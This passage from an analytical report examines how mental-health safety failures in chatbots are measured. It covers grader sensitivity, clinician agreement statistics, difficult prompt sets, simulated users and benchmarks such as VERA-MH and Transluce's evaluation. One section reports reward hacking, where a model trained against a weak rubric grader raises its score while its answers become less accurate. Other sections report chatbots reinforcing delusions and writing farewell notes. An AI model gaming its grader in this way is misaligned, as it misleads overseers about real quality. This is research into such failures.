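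For a before-and-after comparison, the simplest solution is to keep the old model's replies and have one version of the grader score them at the same time as the new model's. A company that deletes conversations after a month has to plan for this, or the two models will be scored by different versions of the grader.

### A production check that caught about one defect in five

Most studies of automated graders report how often the graders agree with people. Agreement can be high even when a grader misses most failures, because most replies are fine. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) instead counts what an automated check missed in a deployed chatbot that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. People read the full transcripts and recorded recurring problems. In one batch, the check had caught 2 of 9 recurring problems (22%, with a 95% interval of 6% to 55%).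 In a batch of 100 conversations, it passed every one, though the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Pooling the batches gives a catch rate of about 18%.

The language model had detected many of the problems. Its notes described a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the scoring guide had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalization), so the model filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check didn't use those scores. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, didn't answer or broke a hard-coded rule.

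So the study is more an example of how language models' findings can get lost than a measurement of how well they grade. It still applies to rare, dangerous failures, because a company's published failure rate depends on the whole grading system, including its categories and the rule for which scores count as failures. The problems that the check missed also tended to depend on several messages. In one test, a customer said they had just realised they were allergic to dairy, then asked to confirm the order anyway. A grader that scores only the tone of the last reply would miss the danger, just as it could miss an earlier mention of suicide.

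The 18% shouldn't be applied to other systems because the conversations were scripted tests that deliberately included many complicated orders. The check would probably have caught a larger share of problems in ordinary traffic. Zhang and colleagues conclude more generally from the batch with no flags that if a check reports a failure rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction still gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. By contrast, it would raise a reported rate of 10% to 50% for a check with 20% sensitivity and no false alarms. The rule of three can supply an upper bound, but that bound must be divided by the sensitivity. A hundred conversations without a flag normally rule out a failure rate above 3%, but with 20% sensitivity they rule out only a rate above 15%. If the sensitivity is unknown, they don't rule out any failure rate.

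### Training a model against its grader

Companies often use graders to train models as well as test them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This removes the failures the grader detects but does nothing about the others.

Suppose that 1,000 sensitive replies include 100 failures, of which the grader catches 90. Training then eliminates 80% of the failures that the grader catches and none of the 10 that it misses, which leaves 28. The measured reduction is 80%, but the true reduction is 72%. The grader's sensitivity has also dropped from 90% to 64% (18 of 28), so any calibration from before the training is now wrong. If training also introduces 20 new failures that the grader misses, the true reduction is 52%, but the measured reduction is still 80%.

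*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this effect on medical and science questions. A grader checked each answer against a list of criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models later checked the same answers against the same list. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Among medical criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied, the share that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65% during training. On a separate medical benchmark, the trained model improved at first, then lost a quarter of its gain.

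A stronger grader greatly reduced the problem. The rejected share in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% and didn't grow. But both graders made the same kinds of mistakes, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A grader could easily make this mistake with a criterion that requires an assistant to acknowledge a user's distress and offer a crisis line.

One precaution is to score the trained model with a different grader. In an *Autorubric* (2026) experiment, the grader used in training gave perfect scores on 21 of 81 prompts before training and 30 after, while another company's model gave 25 before and 26 after. The second grader scored newly generated replies, so chance may explain some of the gap. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) avoids this by having two graders score the same replies every 20 training steps. A constant bias in either grader would shift all its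 scores by the same amount, so it couldn't explain one grader's scores rising while the other's fall.

A second grader doesn't help if the criteria are incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger grader, judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without the list preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant. To detect a similar decline in ChatGPT, OpenAI would need people to judge some replies without the taxonomies it uses for both training and measurement.

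## How far clinicians agree on what counts as a failure

Correcting for a grader's errors means treating someone's verdict as the truth. For conversations about suicide or psychosis, that verdict usually comes from a clinician, but clinicians who read the same reply often disagree. OpenAI reported that its experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Raw percentages like these overstate agreement, because two people will often give the same verdict by chance.

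### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two clinicians judge the same 200 replies, and each calls 70% of them acceptable.

| | Second clinician: acceptable | Second clinician: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: acceptable | 115 | 25 | 140 |
| First clinician: failure | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

They agree on 150 replies, or 75%. But if each had handed out the same number of verdicts at random, both would have said "acceptable" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and "failure" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they would have agreed on 58%. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from chance towards perfect agreement:

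*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa here is (0.75 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. In the table, when one clinician calls a reply a failure, the other agrees only 35 times out of 60.

OpenAI didn't publish the marginal rates (the share of replies that each clinician called undesirable), so nobody outside the company can calculate kappa for its clinicians' ratings. If every clinician called half of the replies undesirable, agreement of 71% to 77% would give a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. At 30%, kappa would be 0.31 to 0.45. At 15%, it would be −0.14 to 0.10, which is close to chance. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair", which means 0.21 to 0.40 on Landis and Koch's scale but 0.40 to 0.59 on Cicchetti's.

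Every disagreement includes one verdict of "undesirable", so clinicians who disagree on 23% of replies must judge at least 11.5% undesirable on average. If OpenAI measured agreement on the same replies it used to compare the models, GPT-4o's failure rate was probably well above the 10% considered earlier.

The studies below use two related measures. Krippendorff's alpha works like kappa but allows more than two raters and ordered categories. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It estimates how much of their variation comes from real differences between replies rather than from the raters.

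All of these measures are hard to interpret when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If two clinicians read 1,000 ordinary replies and flag 10 each, with 5 flags in common, they agree on 99% of the replies, but kappa is only 0.49. The low kappa is useful here because it reflects that each clinician flagged only half of the replies the other did. Ten physicians who marked AI answers for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed 80% to 89% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.56 to 0.66. A low value can also be an artefact of scores that almost never vary. This happened in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), where alpha was slightly negative for the four models on which the raters agreed most. Publishing the whole table of verdicts is safer than publishing any single coefficient.

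### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The most pessimistic evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), in which four models each answered 90 invented messages about problems ranging from suicidal thoughts to ADHD. The messages varied in severity and in how openly the user described the problem. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session, then separately scored all 360 replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply.

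| Factor | ICC | Rater A, mean | Rater B, mean | Rater C, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
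| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every factor's ICC is below 0.40, which is poor by the usual convention. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises reliability only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that raters disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm. The average deviation between raters was 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. Disagreement was as high for replies about hallucinations as for those about suicidal thoughts. The gap of 0.14 points between suicide and ADHD (interval 0.02 to 0.26) is statistically significant but not large.

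Psychiatrists appear to tolerate different amounts of risk and to have different views about how directive an AI should be. In interviews, Rater A described first asking whether a reply could hurt someone. Rater B worried about replies so cold that the person closes the chat and never tries again. Rater C cared most about the user's cultural and social context, which the model has no access to. A reply that immediately gives a suicidal person a hotline number and little else could easily pass with Rater A and fail with Rater B.

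The raters disagreed most clearly about boundaries. Rater C gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained that a high score required the model to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. For Rater A, it was enough that the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that Rater A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold clinical philosophies that are coherent but incompatible. Averaging their scores, they conclude, therefore gives a standard that none of the psychiatrists believes in. They doubt that more calibration would help, because raters might learn to conform. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026) reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, the answers on safety, empathy and correctness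 were again almost evenly split.

The interviews make this convincing for boundaries, but I-know-it-when-I-see-it scales probably account for some of the rest.

In the rubric, a reply that scores 2 on boundaries both lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A reply that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description. A tighter rubric would have brought the scores closer together, although whoever wrote it would have had to decide whether an AI must always identify itself. Each psychiatrist also scored each reply only once, so there is no measure of how consistent their own scores were.

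Jafari and colleagues interpret Rater C's high harm scores as a sign that this rater saw more potential for harm, but in their rubric a 5 means no foreseeable harm. On that scale, Rater C was the strictest about empathy and boundaries but the least worried about danger. Most harm scores were also near the top of the scale, so they varied little, which lowers the ICC. The study is therefore strong evidence that psychiatrists disagree about what makes a reply good, but weaker evidence that they disagree about which replies are dangerous.

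### Studies with better agreement

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, developed at the mental health company Spring Health. To validate it, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, 2026) had three clinicians rate each of 90 simulated conversations on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. Their answers on a 30-item form led to one of four ratings: best practice, suboptimal, high potential for harm, or not relevant.

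Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating 83% of the time, and alpha was 0.77 (95% interval 0.71 to 0.82). OpenAI's 77% is further below this than the six-point gap suggests, because raters agree by chance less often when there are four categories. The published share of each rating implies chance agreement of about 28%, and (0.83 − 0.28) / 0.72 is roughly the reported alpha. The published counts also imply that when one clinician saw a high potential for harm, a colleague agreed at least 72% of the time.

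The most common type of remaining disagreement, 63 of 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which are opposite ends of the scale. A single item on the form can move a rating from one to the other, so two clinicians can disagree this much when they differ only on whether a chatbot adequately encouraged someone to seek help.

In an earlier trial, described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians with limited training and a less clear rubric gave the same conversation different ratings 57% of the time. The team then revised the rubric and trained its raters more thoroughly, and agreement rose from 43% to 83% in the later trial. The two trials used different conversations and clinicians, so they don't isolate the effect of these changes, but the size of the increase strongly suggests that disagreement on this subject can be reduced.

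Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, also got good agreement, this time on psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into messages from users with delusions or hallucinations and collected replies from four models. Two people judged each reply on seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether it validated the delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Their kappa was 0.80 over 448 judgments. They then settled their differences by discussion, and the best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a kappa of 0.75 with the result. (An earlier abstract by Reese and colleagues gave 0.76.)

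Neither of the two people had clinical training. They agreed more closely than the Stanford psychiatrists because they were answering narrower questions, but that doesn't make their answers better. A reply fails one of the seven questions if it challenges a delusion, and fails others if it gives any advice beyond a referral or encourages the user to continue the conversation. As an example of its improvement, OpenAI's announcement includes a reply to the user who believed that aircraft were stealing their thoughts. The reply states that "No aircraft or outside force can steal or insert your thoughts", suggests breathing exercises and asks what feels most frightening. It would probably fail three of the seven questions.

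### Why the results differ

Agreement seems to depend most on the form of the question. Two people can check whether a reply mentions professional help, and Gemini matched the human consensus perfectly on that criterion. They have more trouble deciding whether a reply "embellishes" a delusion, and a majority vote of three model judges reached a kappa of only 0.34 on that criterion. Five-point scales for empathy or actionability leave even more to the rater's judgment.

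Agreement also depends on what clinicians are judging. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists rated the suicide risk in 20 online posts, and their weighted kappas, which count near misses as partial agreement, were 0.94 to 0.96. The sample is very small, but the result suggests that clinicians may agree more about how much danger a person is in than about how a chatbot should respond. If so, estimates of how many conversations are sensitive could be more reliable than estimates of how many replies fail.

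Training and shared habits also help clinicians agree. All of the VERA-MH raters worked for Spring Health, and they received feedback after each batch of 30 conversations. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that sharing an employer may have inflated the raters' agreement. A structured rubric isn't enough by itself to produce high agreement. In *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), clinicians helped refine 22 criteria over 11 rounds, but alpha among the three who rated each conversation was still only 0.55.

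Consensus labels make agreement look higher because they remove some disagreement before anyone measures it. The VERA-MH model judge had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority verdict, but when Bentley and colleagues treated it as one more rater alongside the individual clinicians, the overall alpha was 0.76. For *K-Bench* (2026), another mental health test, the investigators formed a consensus from the clinicians' ratings and then reviewed it themselves. This process can produce better labels, but a judge's agreement with them doesn't show how often it would agree with a randomly chosen clinician.

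The mix of cases can have a similar effect. In SAFE-Teen, the model judge matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 verdicts, mostly because both decided that a criterion didn't apply. Only 58 of the verdicts concerned how well the chatbot handled something, and alpha on those was 0.66. The 612 verdicts also exclude 46 cases in which no two clinicians agreed.

Agreement depends on which model wrote the replies. The VERA-MH judge's alpha with the clinicians' majority was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 for Gemini 3. A company that measures agreement on its old model's replies can't assume that its clinicians will agree as well about a new model's replies.

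### What disagreement does to a reduction

SAFE-Teen also provides a real example of how the size of a reduction depends on what counts as a failure. Mock and colleagues tested 18 chatbots with and without an instruction that the user was a teenager who needed extra care. With the instruction, the share of outright failures on the emotional dependence criterion fell from 54% to 15%, a 72% reduction, but the share of partial passes rose from 42% to 67%. If partial passes also count as failures, the failure rate fell only from 96% to 82%, a 15% reduction.

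Clinicians can produce the same effect by counting different kinds of replies as failures. Suppose three of them judge 400 sensitive replies from an old model and 400 from a new one. The first rejects only dangerous replies. The second also rejects replies that ignore the user's distress, and the third rejects all of these plus any that omit a disclaimer.

| | Failures before | Failures after | Reduction |
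|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician | 15 | 12 | 20% |
| Second clinician | 40 | 14 | 65% |
| Third clinician | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Majority vote | 40 | 14 | 65% |

Each standard includes the one before it, so the majority vote always matches the second clinician's here. The company could announce a 65% reduction backed by a clinical panel, even though two of the panel's three members saw a much smaller reduction. The first clinician's result is also compatible with anything from a 63% reduction to a 71% increase, so the panel has little evidence that dangerous replies became rarer.

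Careless or inconsistent judgments usually make an improvement look smaller, as a grader's false alarms do. Suppose an update cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 3.5%, and each clinician misses 10% of failures and wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable replies. The measured rate falls from 13.5% to 8%, a reduction of 41% instead of 65%. Two such clinicians would still agree on about 90% of replies from before the update if they made their mistakes independently. Errors like these may partly explain why the reductions OpenAI's clinicians found (39% to 52%) were smaller than its production estimates.

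The same people should also judge both models. If the third clinician in the table rated the old model and the second rated an identical new one, recorded failures would fall from 80 to 40. A consistent difference in strictness distorts the comparison less when every rater judges every reply. In the study of escalating delusions, one of the four raters gave noticeably higher scores than the others on one scale, but the raters typically agreed to within three days on when a model's behaviour had changed. The company should mix the old and new replies and hide which model wrote each one.

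### Reporting more than one standard

A company that uses several clinicians as raters can publish each one's failure rate before and after the update, as in the table above, along with how often each pair agreed. This requires no additional ratings. If the reduction is between 55% and 70% for every clinician, their disagreements hardly affect the claim. If it ranges from 20% to 65% across clinicians, the company should publish that range instead of the majority's figure. Jafari and colleagues also propose that experts state their clinical approach before rating, which would help readers understand why the results differ.

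Estimates of failure rates should separate failures by severity, which OpenAI's production estimates don't do. VERA-MH's distinction between suboptimal replies and replies with a high potential for harm would be enough.

The company can also calculate the reduction for only the replies that every clinician rejected. Few people would dispute that these replies were bad, but there will be fewer of them, so the interval will be wider. The disputed replies still belong in the report, as a separate count. In the Stanford study, seven of the ten replies that divided the psychiatrists most were about suicide or self-harm, so a company that left out disputed replies would exclude many of the conversations it most needs to get right.

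## Difficult prompt sets and simulated users

In the running example, finding 40 failures means filtering about 890,000 real messages to select replies for clinicians to rate. It is far easier to write to the assistant as a suicidal person might and see how it replies. A tester can do this before release, when no real user is at risk. The tester can also test another model on the same situation and publish the transcripts, which a company could hardly do with its users' private messages.

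The drawback of a constructed test is that its failure rate does not show how often failures occur in real traffic. The tester chooses how often each situation appears, whereas a random sample of traffic contains situations roughly in proportion to how often they occur.

### Prompts that a model has already failed

Testers usually leave out easy conversations, because a model that passes nearly all of them leaves testers little to fix. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* quotes OpenAI as saying that the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's general health test, "were selected for difficulty". OpenAI built its mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find out what to fix, but it can make a new model look much better than the old one when it is not.

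Suppose a company has 5,000 prompts, and its model fails each one 20% of the time by chance. The company runs every prompt once, gets 1,000 failures, and keeps those prompts as its difficult set. The model's recorded failure rate on this set is 100%. If the company runs the set again, about 200 of the 1,000 replies will be bad, so the failure rate will appear to have fallen by 80% even though the model has not changed.

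Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The company selected the prompts for bad luck, and the bad luck didn't repeat. The effect is smaller when some prompts are truly harder than others. A prompt that fails with probability *p* has a chance *p* of entering the set, and then a chance *p* of failing again, so

*failure rate on a rerun = (average of p²) / (average of p)*

If half of the prompts fail 38% of the time and the other half fail 2% of the time, the average failure rate is still 20%, but the rate on the rerun is 36%, an apparent reduction of 64%. If a fifth of the prompts always fail and the rest never do, the rate on the rerun is 100% and there is no false improvement.

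Requiring a prompt to fail three times in a row before adding it to the set doesn't help much. In the example with rates of 38% and 2%, this rule would exclude almost all of the easy prompts, but the remaining prompts would still fail only 38% of the time on the next run.

The fix is to run the old model again on the finished set and use only the fresh replies as its baseline. In the first example, both sets of fresh replies would contain about 20% failures, and the company would have no improvement to report. OpenAI seems to have done something like this in October 2025, because the August version of GPT-5 failed in 73% of the difficult mental health conversations. The figure would have been 100% if OpenAI had kept only that model's failures and counted the original replies.

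### Weaknesses that lie elsewhere

Some failures happen every time a prompt is run. For example, a model might consistently miss suicidal intent when a user expresses it in a certain kind of slang. Rerunning the old model will correctly show that it still fails these prompts, but comparing it with a new model can be unfair anyway.

Suppose two models are given the same 1,000 prompts. Each model fails 100 of them every time, and both fail 20 of the same prompts. The models are equally good overall, but the choice of test set determines which one looks better.

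| Test set | Old model fails | New model fails | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | none |
| The old model's 100 failures | 100 (100%) | 20 (20%) | 80% cut |
| The new model's 100 failures | 20 (20%) | 100 (100%) | fivefold increase |
| All 180 prompts that defeat either model | 100 (56%) | 100 (56%) | none |

The set of 180 is fair because it contains every failure of both models. But to find the new model's failures, the company has to grade it on all 1,000 prompts, and by then it already knows how the two models compare. A cheaper substitute is a set drawn from the failures of several other models outside the comparison, although this will still favour whichever model resembles them least.

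The bias is probably strongest when a company tests its own updates, because engineers who have a list of failures will try to fix them. The fixes are real and may help many people. But if the same training made the model worse at something else, a set built from the old model's mistakes may contain no prompts that reveal it.

Difficult sets also become less useful as models improve. The October GPT-5 scored 98.6% on the later version of OpenAI's emotional reliance test. That score would mean 14 failures in a set of 1,000 prompts. If the next model failed 7, the interval for the change in the failure rate would run from an 80% cut to a 24% increase. The company then needs harder prompts, and the easiest way to find them is to select again from the current model's failures.

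### Letting a language model play the user

In a fixed prompt, the earlier conversation never changes. If the tester grades the reply to the tenth message, the model must continue from earlier replies that it may never have given. It might have detected the danger at the third message, or made a mistake there that changed the rest of the conversation.

A simulated user avoids this, because a second language model plays the person and reacts to whatever the assistant writes. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) explains why Spring Health's suicide test uses this method. Scripts can't respond to the chatbot, and asking people to pretend to be suicidal raises ethical questions and is too expensive to repeat for every new model.

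The VERA-MH simulator receives one of 100 personas, which specify details such as age, suicide risk, social isolation and recent troubles. The recommended test runs two conversations per persona, of up to 30 turns each. A separate model then judges every conversation with a version of the form that the clinicians used.

The first simulated users weren't very convincing. They wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time, sometimes described their state of mind between asterisks, and thanked the chatbot profusely. Belli and colleagues instructed later versions to match the persona's style and to leave if they didn't expect to learn anything more. Many then ended the conversation in apparent frustration, which seems much closer to how real users behave.

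These details can raise or lower the measured failure rate. If a simulated user gratefully accepts every suggestion, giving a hotline number looks like a complete solution, but some real people in the Claude study angrily refused one. A simulated user told to keep pushing for a bad answer will produce more failures than most real users would.

Simulated users can also write realistic messages while having unrealistic combinations of traits. Within each level of suicide risk, Belli and colleagues assigned most of the traits of VERA-MH's personas randomly and independently, so a persona's isolation is unrelated to its history of suicidal thoughts. In real people, such traits often go together. *K-Bench* started instead from narratives based on lived experience, with guidance from a ten-person panel that included former patients and clinicians. This should preserve more of the connections between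 people's problems, although a language model still has to play the user.

Replacing the model behind the simulated user changes the test, just as replacing the grader does. The tester then needs to run new conversations with the old assistant too, even if that assistant's behavior hasn't changed.

### Transluce's evaluation

In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published what is probably the largest independent test of how assistants respond to people in a mental health crisis. It created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult edge cases. These users talked to 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

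The test produced more than 50,000 conversations and a million messages. On average, each conversation had about 20 messages, and each variant had about 650 conversations, or roughly four with each simulated user.

Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with a group of more than 30 clinical experts. Half have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are more exploratory, and Transluce identified them during the evaluation. They include helping with creative writing when the details suggest it may be about the user's own suicide.

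Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges using human labels, automated diagnostics and anonymised information about real use of ChatGPT and Claude. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, explain that companies scanned a week of their users' chats and shared patterns but not the conversations. Comparing simulated users with these patterns is a better check than asking whether a simulated message looks natural, but it works best for typical users. Edge cases are untypical by design, so a week's patterns are unlikely to show whether Transluce simulated them well.

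The newest models did far better than some older ones. Transluce found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users with human support more often. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The relative reduction could therefore be anywhere from 48% (from 69% to 36%) to 98% (from 82% to 2%), depending on the models compared.

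Chance is unlikely to explain this. Conversations with the same simulated user aren't independent, and perhaps only some of the 157 users had delusions or mania. But even if each rate were based on only 50 independent conversations, the interval around 36% would run from about 24% to 50%, and the interval around 69% from about 55% to 80%. The worst of the newest models would still be clearly better than the best of the three older ones.

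It is less certain how well the results for older models describe what people experienced at the time. The consumer apps no longer offer those models, so Transluce could test them only through the API, the interface developers use to build a model into their own software. The models may have had different instructions and safeguards in the apps.

Many of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and suicide-related creative writing even when the user's distress should have been apparent. Fried and Mills report that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. For example, a model may urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note. Older models were more likely to produce the harmful material without expressing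 concern.

A grader that checks only for a hotline number would pass the reply with the farewell note. If updates add hotline numbers faster than they remove harmful content, this grader will overstate the improvement for users. Transluce scores each behaviour separately, so such a reply counts both for and against the model.

### Chatbot apps and developer APIs

Most outside researchers test models through the API, but most people use an app such as ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to study the difference. Transluce found that models were not generally safer in the apps than through the API, apart from the apps' banners displaying crisis resources.

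So for current models from these three companies, an API test is a reasonable guide to what the model will write in the app. The finding also gives some reason to doubt that an app's other safeguards greatly reduce bad replies, but it isn't conclusive, because some protections, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, depend on a history that a simulated user may not have.

The exception for banners matters when a test counts missing referrals. VERA-MH, for example, evaluates only the model's text, not pop-ups or anything else on the screen. A conversation with no hotline number in the text could therefore fail the test even if the app displayed one directly above the conversation.

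### Pressure, referrals and weighted scores

Other recent tests measure different failures. The *Nature Medicine* paper *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes SIM-VAIL, short for "simulated vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops". Across 810 conversations, chatbots often amplified the vulnerabilities of simulated users.

SIM-VAIL combines five conditions (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from the chatbot. These include agreement with a harmful belief, support for a risky action and reassurance that nothing is wrong. This gives 30 kinds of user, with an average of 27 conversations each.

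One simulated user with obsessive-compulsive disorder keeps asking for a guarantee that what they fear won't happen. The first reassuring reply might be kind, but by the tenth the chatbot is reinforcing the compulsion. A test that grades each reply separately would probably miss this.

The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* includes the simulated users' instructions, which are to steer the conversation towards their goal without stating it. The scores therefore describe how chatbots behave under steady pressure. The instructions also forbid asking for suicide methods or step-by-step plans. This precaution is understandable, but it means SIM-VAIL provides little evidence about one of the most dangerous failures, in which an assistant describes a method to someone who asked for it.

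Its automated judge scores conversations from 1 to 10 on 13 mental health scales, including self-harm enablement and excessive agreement. Percentage reductions in these scores are hard to interpret. On most of the scales, 1 means no problem, so a fall in the average from 4 to 3 is a 25% reduction in the score but a 33% reduction in the distance from a perfect score. Neither percentage measures the reduction in the number of failures, because the tester would first have to decide which scores count as failures.

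Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, took a more direct approach with DistressBench. In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported the benchmark's main result, that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often don't refer users to help. *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that Scale AI tested 25 models, and that in about 35% of conversations they recognised the distress but did not direct the user to a resource such as a suicide hotline.

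Voss's title wrongly presents the 35% as a share of chatbots (about nine of the 25), when Scale AI counted conversations. An average across models can also hide large differences. The 35% could come from 25 similar models, or from nine that hardly ever refer anyone and 16 that nearly always do.

The models referred users less often as conversations grew longer. This is striking if Scale AI counted a referral anywhere in the conversation, because a longer conversation gives the model more chances to make one. In Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), a psychologist at Mpathic, a company that tests chatbots, similarly observed that advice tends to get worse in extended conversations.

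However, a referral is only a proxy for help. Voss cites Kelly Zuromski of the nonprofit Crisis Text Line, who notes that it is uncertain who follows through on a referral and how well the handoff works. A model could score perfectly on referrals by pasting a hotline number into every reply, but this would probably drive some people away.

OpenAI's MentalHealthBench is broader, with conversations that range from ordinary difficulties to emergencies and users who include teenagers, carers and other adults. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents it as an open benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, and argues that earlier tests concentrated on emergencies and neglected the rest of what people discuss. DoNews' *OpenAI发布心理健康对话基准MentalHealthBench* (2026), a machine-written news brief, reports that it has 1,215 synthetic conversations in 19 languages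 and 5,262 weighted criteria.

Each conversation is scored on about four weighted criteria, and the resulting score doesn't show how often a model fails. A model that earns 80% of the points in every conversation gets the same average as one that earns full marks in 80% of conversations and nothing in the rest. The second model is much more dangerous if the zeros come from emergencies. To estimate a reduction in serious failures, a reader would need separate results for the emergency conversations, including the number in which the model missed a critical criterion.

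OpenAI now uses all of these approaches. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, has separate sections for challenging prompts, MentalHealthBench and adversarial user simulations. So does its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Why the failure rates differ

Failure rates for recent models vary widely across these tests and a few others. Transluce found that models almost never endorsed suicide but reinforced delusions or mania up to 36% of the time. Scale AI put the rate of missing referrals at about 35%. Vals AI, another testing company, found safety errors in nearly 30% of simulated conversations about teenagers' mental health, according to Voss. Yet in the study of real conversations, Ash failed to offer crisis resources in only 3 of 80 confirmed cases.

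Much of the variation comes from what each tester counts as a failure. Endorsing suicide is worse and rarer than omitting a hotline number. The assistants also differ. Ash, for example, was designed for mental health support. But even with one model and one definition of failure, the choice of simulated users can completely change the result.

A hypothetical model fails 2% of the time when users state the danger plainly, 20% when they only hint at it and 50% when they keep pressing for agreement. An update lowers these rates to 1%, 4% and 45%. Three testers each choose a different mix of users.

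| Plain / hinting / pressing | Old model fails | New model fails | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 15% / 5% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 49% |
| A third of each | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| 10% / 30% / 60% | 36% | 28% | 22% |

All three testers could be careful and honest. The percentage reduction depends on the mix of users as much as the failure rate does, so a reader who dismisses the failure rate as artificial can't still rely on the percentage reduction. That reduction carries over to real traffic only if the update cuts failures by the same percentage for every kind of user, or if the test has the same mix of users as real traffic.

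There is some evidence that models vary in this way. Mpathic found that they generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, and missed more of the subtle signs in conversations about eating disorders.

None of the tests is designed to reproduce the mix in real traffic. In VERA-MH, clinicians gave 30% of personas a high suicide risk, 30% a medium risk and 30% a low risk, and used the other 10% as a control group. OpenAI estimates that only 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Fixing the proportions in advance is good test design because it guarantees enough cases at each level, but it means that the average over all personas can't be used as an estimate of prevalence.

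Combining these numbers requires three assumptions, any of which could be badly wrong. If more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning in ChatGPT, and models fail to refer 35% of simulated users in distress, then at least 350,000 people a week would seem to go without a referral. The calculation assumes that Scale AI's simulated users resemble those million people, that ChatGPT does as well as the average of 25 models, and that no banner appears in the app.

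A tester could do better by estimating the share of each kind of conversation in real traffic and weighting the results to match, as in stratified sampling. MHUsage, a Transluce dataset describing how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, might help estimate the shares of common situations, but someone would still have to count the rare ones before weighting them.

### Comparing models with the same users

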